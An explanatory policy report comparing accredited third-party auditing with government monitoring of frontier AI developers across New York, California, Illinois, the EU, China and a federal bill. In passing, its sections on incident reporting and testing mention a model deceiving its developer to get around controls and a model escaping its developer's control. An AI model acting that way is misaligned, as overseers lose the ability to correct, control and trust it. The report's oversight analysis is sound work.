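# Accredited third-party auditing and mandatory government monitoring of AI: how to choose between them and combine them

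## Accredited auditors and government monitors

A government that sets safety rules for an industry has to find out whether companies obey them. It can leave the checking to private auditors whom an official body has approved as competent and independent, which is called accredited third-party auditing. It can also do the checking itself, through government monitoring, by requiring companies to register and report, testing their products and sending inspectors. Electrical goods, medicines, aircraft and company accounts all go through some version of these checks, and in the 2020s lawmakers in China, Europe and several American states began to apply them to artificial intelligence.

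Accredited auditors and government monitors mainly target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes identify these companies mostly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations and place heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

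### The accreditation chain

An accredited audit splits the work into five jobs: writing the standard, approving the auditor, checking the company, receiving the report, and punishing a company that fails.

Private standards organizations, of which UL is the best known, write the technical rules for a coffee machine in an American office, such as how much current may leak and how hot the casing may get. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for safety at work, approves the laboratories that may test against such rules and requires them to be independent of manufacturers. The manufacturer chooses and pays one of these laboratories, which tests samples, permits its mark on the machine, and returns to the factory from time to time to check that new machines still match the ones it tested. The laboratory and the manufacturer keep the file. OSHA gets no routine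 report on the machine, and everyone else sees only the mark. An OSHA inspector who finds unapproved equipment in the office can cite the employer, and OSHA can withdraw its recognition of a careless laboratory.

Accreditation is OSHA's approval of the laboratory, and certification is the laboratory's approval of the machine. The difference matters because an official body can accredit organizations carefully and those organizations can still issue bad certificates. In European Union law, a notified body is a private organization that a member state has designated to certify products. Recent American laws and bills on AI use the term independent verification organization, or IVO, for a private auditor of AI that a government has licensed or designated.

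The jobs can fail separately. A strict laboratory may test to a lax standard, or a truthful report may reach only the client who paid for it. Regulators worry most about the false pass, a report that a company complies when it does not. The usual remedy is a back-check, in which someone else repeats part of the audit to see whether the first auditor told the truth. Accreditation therefore never removes the need for state oversight, but it lets the state watch some twenty laboratories instead of every electrical product on the market, which is the main reason to use it.

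An auditor judges a company against stated rules, while an evaluator tests what a model can do or tends to do. One organization may do both, and for electrical goods the two jobs nearly merge because the standard names a quantity that a meter can measure. No such meter exists for AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and finds little agreement on which risks matter most. An auditor can therefore correctly confirm that a company ran every test it promised without anyone knowing whether those tests would have caught the danger.

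### Four tools of the state

Governments have four tools for monitoring AI: registration, reporting, testing and inspection. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is a useful example because the state has set up the first three but not inspection.

Registration puts companies, models or auditors on an official list. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 2026 bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its owners (for a private company, everyone with 5% or more) and three contact people. Companies renew it every two years, and the state publishes the list. Registration gives officials a contact at each company but doesn't assess whether its models are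 safe.

Reporting rules oblige companies to hand over information on a schedule or after an event. New York requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, and to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, counts as an incident in New York only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company may not have to report a theft that hurts no one. The definition in a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, has no such condition, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). New York's definition does cover one case without injury, in which a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic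 risk. Whatever the definition, the company writes the report, so officials learn only what it noticed and chose to disclose.

Testing removes part of that dependence, because officials or researchers working for them examine the product directly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) are government bodies that test AI models. In November 2026 New York added a state center at Binghamton University, whose researchers will study whether AI systems are secure, open to manipulation or capable of producing dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). More than 80 scientists will contribute, with computing power from a $500 million public-private partnership. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the center can study only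 what companies disclose publicly, which leaves out unreleased models.

Inspection would fill that gap. An inspector goes into the company, reads its records, examines its systems and questions its staff. The RAISE Act does not let officials inspect AI companies, though it lets them add reporting and publication duties by regulation. Some AI companies have let in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. They see much of what an inspector would see, but unlike an inspector, they need the company's permission.

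Hardly any system uses only auditors or only officials. OSHA relies on private laboratories to check machines and on its own inspectors to check workplaces. New York does not require audits, but large developers there must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk and publish how much outside evaluators contributed to the assessment of each new model. Illinois collects nearly the same reports as New York and will also require yearly private audits. It is therefore more useful to ask which checks a law assigns to auditors and which to officials than to classify the law as one type or the other.

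### Five measures

Five measures make the two arrangements comparable: cost, coverage, incentives, capture and enforcement.

The cost of a check includes all the money and staff time it uses, whoever pays: the auditor's fee, the official's salary, and the hours the company's engineers spend answering both. Shifting a cost to someone else does not reduce it. Government monitoring can spare the taxpayer too, although people often give this as a reason to choose private auditing. New York, for example, will charge its large developers the full cost of administering the RAISE Act, in pro rata shares.

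Coverage is the share of companies, models and activities that a check reaches, and how closely it examines them. The 10²⁶ threshold misses any dangerous model trained with less compute. A system may also reach every company on the list but examine only their published documents.

Incentives are what each party gains or loses by telling the truth. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, bases its case for AI auditors on reputation. It argues that accounting firms stake their names on their clients' books, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after signing off on Enron's. The example is at least as strong as evidence against relying on reputation, because Andersen had as much reputation to lose as any auditor and signed anyway, and its punishment came after investors had lost their money.

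Capture occurs when an auditor or regulator comes to serve the interests of those it checks. It can happen without bribery. An auditor with few clients cannot easily afford to lose one, and an official may hope for a job at a company they oversee. Frontier AI has few companies and few experts, so both third-party auditing and government monitoring are vulnerable to capture.

Enforcement covers the consequences of a failed check and how certain they are. Under New York's act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These fines apply only to large developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

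### What there is to check at a frontier developer

All three state laws target catastrophic risk, which they define almost identically as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Given that purpose, an auditor or monitor has four things to check.

One standard auditors can use is the company's published safety framework. In New York it must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the review before release, and the response to incidents. Auditors routinely check conduct against a document, and the RAISE Act makes a company's breach of its own framework a punishable violation. The problem is that the legislature chose the topics but each company writes its own framework,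 and a vague framework is harder to breach than a precise one.

Security, the most familiar of the four, concerns whether outsiders or disloyal staff could steal or alter the weights of an unreleased model. Testing for dangerous abilities requires evaluators, who have to find out whether a model can give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control.

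The last thing to check is how a company uses models internally, which is the hardest for an outsider to see. The RAISE Act requires a public transparency report only when a company deploys a model, which the act defines as making it available to a third party, so a company that keeps a strong model for its own engineers doesn't have to publish one. The company must still explain in its framework how it manages the risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If it has assessed these risks, it must also send the state a confidential summary of the assessments every three months, unless the two agree on another schedule.

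### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Developers must publish frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law is weaker on verification. It does not require independent audits, and GovAI concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

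New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and then replaced its text with one close to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's note *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are now identical. New York's additions are mostly administrative: the registry, the 72-hour deadline, the charge on developers, and a dedicated office inside the Department of Financial Services. Its act has no whistleblower provisions, which is a real loss because regulators otherwise depend on what companies choose to tell them.

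That machinery is very new. The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Its registration portal opened in November, and the Binghamton center will help the office review the companies' frameworks (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). On November 17 the attorney general set up a unit to lead enforcement of the act (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026).

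### Where the law stands in December 2026

On November 18, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and ongoing oversight of developers, as Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. The recommendations are not yet binding. The next day, Representative Lori Trahan released a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act. The bill introduced in July would have barred states from imposing new duties of this kind, but the revision would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full revised text had not appeared by the end of November. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

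| Law | Type of check | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Both | In force in stages; the European Commission oversees general-purpose models, and notified bodies certify some high-risk systems as those rules phase in |
| China's filing rules | State monitoring | In force; providers file public-facing generative AI services with the internet regulator |
| California SB 53 | State monitoring | In force since January 2026 |
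| New York RAISE Act | State monitoring | Takes effect January 1, 2027; registration open |
| Illinois SB 315 | Both | Takes effect January 1, 2027; yearly audits from January 1, 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Audit | Enacted in 2026; standards for auditors and a state registry of them |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Both | Bill only, under revision; would combine licensed auditors with federal registration and reporting |

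## Deciding which checks the government should do itself

A government that wants both private auditors and its own inspectors has to decide which of them does each check. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) offers a three-step method, based on a comparison of how nine regimes for checking companies divide the work between officials and private firms.

Eight of the nine regimes are American, and they cover civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, the rating of financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defense contractors and the power grid. The ninth is the European Union's oversight of large online platforms. The researchers split every audit into three jobs: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. For an AI model, that could mean choosing a set of questions, running the model on them, and deciding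 whether the score is concerning. An agency can do one job itself and leave the others to someone else.

### The three steps

The first step is to judge how critical a check is, based on four factors that Stein and colleagues rated low, medium or high from public figures. Severity is how badly a failure could hurt people outside the company, with ratings taken from the UK's National Risk Register. Uncertainty is how poorly experts understand the risk, measured roughly by the length of the relevant international standards and the share of them still in draft. Information sensitivity is how much damage a leak of the audited information could do, judged by the strictest secrecy rules that apply to it. Verification cost is the effort needed to establish that a company complies, which ranges from checking documents to running experiments on the product in use.

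When these ratings are high, the auditor's independence matters more than efficiency, and a government body or a government-appointed auditor should do the check. An auditor chosen by the company is acceptable only where experts understand the risks well and the test procedure is standard.

For less critical checks, the question becomes who already has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. Market concentration matters here because it affects how many audits someone has to do. Its measure, the Herfindahl index, is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares of the market:

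HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The study measures market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal companies score 10 × 10² = 1,000. The study counts any market above 1,000 as highly concentrated. Where a few companies dominate, an agency that hires slowly can still keep up with the audits. The study also considers how scarce the necessary skills are, measured by salaries, and how much attention the public pays to the industry's risks, measured by news search results. Public attention makes it easier to build a government team.

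The last step matches the check to one of four kinds of auditor. Government bodies face public scrutiny but adapt slowly. Government-appointed auditors have specialist skills and an incentive to work carefully so that they are appointed again. Auditors chosen by the company are more flexible but have an incentive to be lenient so that they are hired again. A company's own staff know the product best but share the company's interests. These are idealized descriptions, and Stein and colleagues concede that many government-appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, for example because they also sell consulting.

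### Nuclear plants and radio devices

| Factor | Nuclear cybersecurity | Radio devices | Advanced AI in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | High | Low | Low to high |
| Uncertainty | Medium | Low | Medium to high |
| Information sensitivity | High | High | Low to high |
| Verification cost | Medium | Medium | Medium to high |
| Market concentration | High | Low | Medium to high |
| Scarcity of skills | Medium | Low | Medium to high |
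| Public attention | High | Low | Medium |

Nuclear power shows how the steps work. The UK register puts the likelihood of a civil nuclear accident below 0.2% but classes its impact as catastrophic, so severity is high. Information about a plant's defenses is restricted for security reasons, so sensitivity is high. Uncertainty is medium because the standards run to more than 2,000 pages but fewer than half are still in draft. Verification cost is medium because auditors rely on inspections and simulations. With two high ratings and two medium ones, the check is critical and needs an independent auditor.

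A government team can also do the work. The industry's Herfindahl index is 1,500, so a team that cannot grow quickly is good enough. A nuclear cybersecurity analyst earns about $122,000, which puts the skills in the middle band. News searches on the subject return 43 million results. The real arrangement fits the method, since officials judge the evidence, which they and the plants' own staff collect, and every kind of auditor helps to develop the tests.

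For radio devices, by contrast, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks only the auditors. The risk register lists no relevant disaster, testers can verify a device without extensive trials, and there are too many different devices for an agency to examine each one. The study's main text rates the sensitivity of the information as relatively low, but its appendix rates it high because export controls apply. Even if the higher rating is right, officials leave the testing to private firms, so sensitivity alone does not seem to determine who should do the testing when the potential harm is small and there are many products.

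### Applying the method to frontier AI

The ratings for AI are much less certain. With low scored as 1 and high as 3, the seven factors average 2.57 for nuclear cybersecurity and 1.43 for radio devices. (The study gives 2.66 for the nuclear case because its tally omits one rating.) Advanced AI could average anywhere from 1.71 to 2.86. That range is as wide as the gap between nuclear plants and radio devices, so the average alone could be used to justify almost any arrangement.

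Half of the range comes from severity and information sensitivity. Rating those two high and every other factor at its lowest plausible value gives a score of 2.29, the same as medical software, where federal officials take part in all three jobs. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether lawmakers think that AI could do grave harm and that leaked test results would be dangerous.

Lawmakers have largely settled the severity rating, since a statute aimed at incidents that kill more than 50 people assumes such incidents are possible. The case for a high sensitivity rating has also grown stronger. The rating was low in 2024 because few laws then restricted information about AI. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Detailed test results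 for a model like that would help an attacker.

Market concentration is easier to rate. Stein and colleagues assumed six companies, two with a quarter of the market each and four with an eighth each, which gives a concentration score of 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875. Any market divided among six companies scores at least 1,667, so concentration stays high as long as about six companies develop frontier AI.

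The study divides AI checks among different kinds of auditors, partly according to how much of the model an auditor needs to see. In a black-box test, the auditor uses only the model's inputs and outputs, as a customer would. In a white-box test, the auditor examines the model's internal workings. A gray-box test falls between the two.

| Check | What the auditor examines | Allocation by Stein and colleagues |
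|---|---|---|
| Governance | Risk management, responsibilities, records | Private auditors under public oversight |
| Security | Protection of systems, sites and data | Private auditors under public oversight, except where a leak of the findings would harm the public |
| Standard model tests | Answers to fixed sets of questions | Possibly private auditors under public oversight |
| Adversarial tests for critical risks | The model with gray-box or white-box access | Government bodies and experts they appoint |

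The team for the adversarial tests might combine officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. The study estimates that the government of a country the size of the United States could need hundreds of employees for its part of the work.

The study's own cases cast doubt on how it allocates security checks. Three of its nine regimes concern cybersecurity, and they divide the checking differently. Officials do much of it at nuclear plants, while private auditors have a large role in the power grid. All three regimes handle sensitive information, but the nuclear industry is also highly concentrated and could cause severe harm. The AI industry is similarly concentrated, and a company that holds the weights of a model able to help build a weapon could cause similarly severe harm. Private auditors can check its passwords, access logs and staff vetting, but officials should at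 least test whether its defenses would stop a foreign intelligence service.

A more basic limit, which Stein and colleagues acknowledge, is that their study describes who audits in each industry but does not measure whether the audits work. It assumes that a regime works well when the auditor's strengths match the industry's conditions. They also acknowledge that their cut-offs between low, medium and high are somewhat arbitrary, and that politics and history helped to shape the regimes. Private firms do most of the work in company accounting, for example, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The fact that private auditors usually do a certain kind of check is therefore weak evidence that they do it well. The method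 is more useful for deciding which questions to ask, and in what order, than for proving the answers.

### The case for private auditors

Brundage and colleagues think private organizations, both commercial and non-profit, should do most of the auditing. The government would accredit them, set minimum standards of independence and competence, and punish negligent or misleading audits, much as it does in company accounting. Several co-authors work for organizations that evaluate or certify technology, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could gain work under such a system, but the arguments for it should still be judged on their merits.

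One reason to leave some checks to accredited auditors is that governments have limited capacity. Frontier AI systems change quickly, and examining them takes specialized skills and continuous access to confidential material. Most governments struggle to hire and keep people with these skills or to match the private sector's pace.

This argument is weaker here because there are only half a dozen companies to check, so a government does not need an inspectorate large enough for thousands. It still needs people who understand the most advanced models, and they are scarce, but private auditors have to recruit from the same small group. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier auditing as they define it does not yet exist, and that most outside evaluators get only black-box access. Some of their best examples of outside testing come from governments. UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems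 in models before release, which the developers then fixed, and both have taken part in the few experiments with deeper access. Private organizations can probably hire faster and pay more, but that does not show that governments cannot do the job.

Another argument for private auditing is that it reduces the danger of concentrating power. Governments will already regulate AI, enforce the rules and use AI for national security. Giving the audits to private bodies spreads oversight across institutions with different incentives and ways of failing.

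This argument is stronger when there are few companies. An administration that tests models, judges the results and can stop a release could punish a company it dislikes, and in an industry of six, one such decision would be enough to distort competition. A separate examiner's report would make that harder to hide, but the protection is limited if the same government can withdraw the examiner's license. Private auditing can concentrate power too, because one firm might end up auditing half the industry. The argument therefore supports having more than one examiner, and the additional one could be a second government body, a foreign institute or a private auditor.

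Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give private organizations a larger role through a proposal they call "regulatory markets". The government would set the outcomes it wants, license private regulators to achieve them, and require every AI company to hire one. Hadfield and Clark expect competition among the regulators to produce better methods than officials would devise alone.

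Such a market seems unlikely to work with six buyers. A private regulator with two equal clients would lose half its income if one of them left for a more lenient rival. The government would also struggle to tell good regulators from bad ones by their results, because the most important result is the absence of catastrophe, and five years without one would look the same under a strict regulator and a careless one. Competition makes more sense for standard black-box tests, which auditors could also sell to insurers and to businesses that use AI.

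The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, has some features of this design. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, describes its tiers. Large developers would be audited every year against their own safety frameworks. Only those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework is adequate. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would examine the market for assessors every year, including its capacity and independence. OpenAI supports the independent audits but not yet the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

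### The case for the state

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026), of the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, questions why anyone would build a private auditing system for about five frontier developers. Khan compares it with FedRAMP, the federal program that clears cloud services for government use. FedRAMP relies on private assessors because officials could not handle the volume, but that reason is weak for so few companies. Government assessors might start sooner, and they might be harder for the companies to influence because the companies would not pay them. They could also work close to the classified information that only the government holds.

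The point about volume is sound and agrees with the concentration step in Stein and colleagues' method. The claim about speed is less certain. Khan also warns that CAISI would have to build several new and scientifically immature functions at once while competing with industry salaries. Government testing removes the auditor's fee as a source of capture, but companies could still influence the agency in other ways. The agency would need to hire people from the companies it examines, and Khan thinks a revolving door is almost unavoidable.

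Some members of Congress also favor government review. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants it to be mandatory for the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough, according to amuse on X. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing program inside the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part before deployment and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Some of the tests would be classified. Few private auditors could both legally compel developers to cooperate and draw on classified information.

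Other calls for the state to lead do not settle who should do the testing. Joseph Miller, the founder of PauseAI UK, told CBS News that companies probably won't protect the public sufficiently unless government steps in. That is a good reason to make checks compulsory, but private auditors could still carry them out. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Someone would still have to determine whether a particular model falls under the ban.

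### Testing and the power to block

Amodei's proposals separate testing from the power to act on the results. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory outside tests of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the others. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorizes and inspects, and the government could block a model's release. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei's second proposal, on November 30, extended the blocking power to training and internal use. Agencies, licensed private organizations or both could again do the testing. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

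Amodei runs one of the companies that such a law would cover, but the argument for mandatory checks is still persuasive. One careless company can endanger the public even if all the others behave well. With six developers, a voluntary scheme that leaves one out misses a sixth of the industry, and that company may well be the one that most needs checking.

If the government can halt training runs or block releases, it needs some staff who have tested frontier models themselves, whoever runs most of the tests. Amodei does not spell this out. An official who halts a training run has to defend that decision against a company whose engineers know the model better than anyone. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that decisions to block or release a model should be time-bound and reversible, so officials would also have to recognize when the danger had passed. They could hardly do either from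 a private auditor's summary. The FRONTIER Act would create the same need, because it would let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

A few companies can still need many checks. If six developers each trained or substantially upgraded four models a year, and each model needed tests for Amodei's four risks, there would be 96 sets of tests a year, not counting governance or security audits. Khan accepts that a mix of government and private assessors would be reasonable as the number of model versions and internal deployments grows.

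The division of work can also change as the tests mature. Stein and colleagues found that in several industries, including aviation and medical products, agencies learned from continued access to companies, wrote more standardized guidelines, and over time passed work to private auditors. Frontier AI could follow the same order, with officials running the new and dangerous tests until the procedures are stable enough for accredited auditors to repeat. When an agency gives up a test, it should pass it to an independent auditor, not back to the developer. Brundage and colleagues blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on excessive self-certification, in which commercial pressure overrode safety.

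## Finding the companies and models to be checked

Before anyone can audit a company or test its model, someone has to know that the law covers it. Private auditors see only the companies that hire them, so they cannot find those that should have hired an auditor and did not. Even a system that leaves every other check to private firms therefore needs the state to list the companies and models the law covers.

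An official can easily list the frontier AI companies, since there are about six and most are in the news. Their models are harder to list because each company may train several a year, keep improving them after release, and reserve some for its own staff.

### Measuring training compute

Lawmakers define frontier models by training compute because a company can estimate it before training starts, and because it depends on chips and time, which leave records. The estimate multiplies four numbers:

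training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

Suppose a company runs 20,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 35% of that speed for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This run passes the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on its 17th day, so the company would have to notify Brussels. The run would have to last about 75 days longer to reach the 10²⁶ threshold in the three American state laws, so the company would have no duty under them.

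An outsider could check the number of chips from purchase records and get an idea of how long they ran from electricity use, but only the company's own logs record the 35%. At 65%, the same chips would cross the American threshold in the same 90 days. Someone who knew only the number of chips and days could conclude that the run used at most 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which isn't enough to tell whether the state laws apply.

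### Notifying the European Commission

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", its term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider, meaning the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. Companies reserve chips long before they use them, so they should usually have to notify the Commission before training ends.

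The provider can argue in its notice that the model does not pose systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified it about. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, it must publish an up-to-date list of the models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets.

A notice identifies a model that officials can examine. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has been able to request information and access to a model for evaluation, and to require a company to reduce a risk. The Commission still describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first choice. New York's registry gives officials less information because it lists companies but not their models.

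### The EU database of high-risk systems

The AI Act also creates a public database for a much larger group, the AI systems that companies use in sensitive areas such as hiring. Providers will have to register these systems before selling them. In July 2026, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed this requirement along with the other rules for high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

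The database will probably start to fill only in December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment delays sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk AI. The registration duty is in section 5, but section 1 contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply, providers have nothing to register. The database will also have gaps at first, because systems already on the market by December 2027 have to comply only if their providers substantially modify them, except that systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030.

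The database's rule on exemptions deserves copying. A provider that decides its system falls in a sensitive area but is not high-risk, for instance because it does only a minor task, must still register, though with simpler information. Officials can then see who has claimed the exemption and question doubtful claims. The Commission proposed letting such providers skip registration, but that change was dropped in negotiations, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

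### China's filing system

China's lists cover services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, with no compute threshold. Regulators can stretch this test to most popular products. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, describes how the system grew in stages. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms meet the test have had to file the algorithm with the authorities and carry out a security assessment. In January 2023, the filing duty was extended to services that generate text, voices or images, and to the companies that supply their technology. Rules specific to generative AI followed in August 2023.

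Before filing a generative AI service in China, a provider assesses it or pays another firm to do so. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 set out how to do the assessment, and a national standard replaced it in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, the provider had to write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers to a sample of 1,000 had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse. Much of the assessment concerns political content, since the rules require providers to respect "core socialist values". The provider then submits the results through its province's cyberspace office, and the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, completes the filing.

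An application that only calls a filed model, for example through an API, has a lighter registration process with the local office. Once live, it must prominently display the model's name and filing number.

| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The latest totals come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), and the earlier ones from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). As ABC Color points out, these totals are not counts of models or companies. One developer can file several services, and many applications can run on one model.

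Beijing has cut its average filing time to two months by guiding applicants one on one, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Shorter waits help companies, but an office can also shorten them by reviewing filings less carefully.

Regulators do look for services that skipped the process. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that a campaign begun in April 2026 had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products by early July. The campaign targeted failure to file, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. The total does not show how many products had failed to file, but it is more than six times the 2,200 entries on both lists at the end of October. Huawei's app store now also checks for a filing, which helps the regulator screen apps where most users find them.

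### The American reporting rule, 2023 to 2025

The United States briefly had a national reporting requirement for frontier AI. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to report if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The reports covered the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests.

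The order also required companies to report large computing clusters, defined mainly by a top speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. This was a useful idea because a building full of machines is harder to hide than a training run, and officials can compare reports of clusters with reports on models. But the 20,000 chips in the example above have a combined top speed of 2 × 10¹⁹, only a fifth of the threshold, so the company would have reported neither its cluster nor its model.

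In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. It never issued a final version, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. He could end the reporting duty alone because an executive order had created it. Repealing the state laws, or the federal registration in the FRONTIER Act if Congress passes it, would take a legislative vote.

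### What thresholds miss

A model's danger depends on what it can do, and training compute is an imperfect measure of that because a model can improve after its initial training. California's SB 53 partly accounts for this by counting the compute that a developer spends on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It does not count improvements from giving the model better tools, letting it work longer on each problem or running many copies together. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation, and get much of the larger model's ability with far less compute.

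Modifications by other companies are even harder to track. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, a third is 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 30 days on all 20,000 chips. Hardly any company adapting a model for its own products would use that much compute, and removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of it.

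For these reasons, a compute threshold works better for deciding when a company must notify the regulator than for deciding which models the law covers. The Commission's power to designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP is valuable because it lets officials act on evidence of what the model can do. But they first have to learn about the model from their own tests, a whistleblower or outside researchers.

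Unreleased models are the largest gap for frontier AI. China's rules for generative AI do not apply to a service that a company never offers to the public. The AI Act regulates models that providers put on the market, so it is doubtful that it covers a model that a developer keeps for its own engineers. New York goes further than either by requiring companies to register and to submit quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. But without a list of each company's models, officials cannot tell whether a summary leaves one out.

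A registry can list the company that published an open-weight model, but it cannot track the copies, which anyone can download. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open model in the world, according to Merits & Tree. An American firm could download such a model, modify it and use it internally without appearing on any list. The states' revenue test weakens coverage further, because developers with less revenue avoid the heavier duties however capable their models are.

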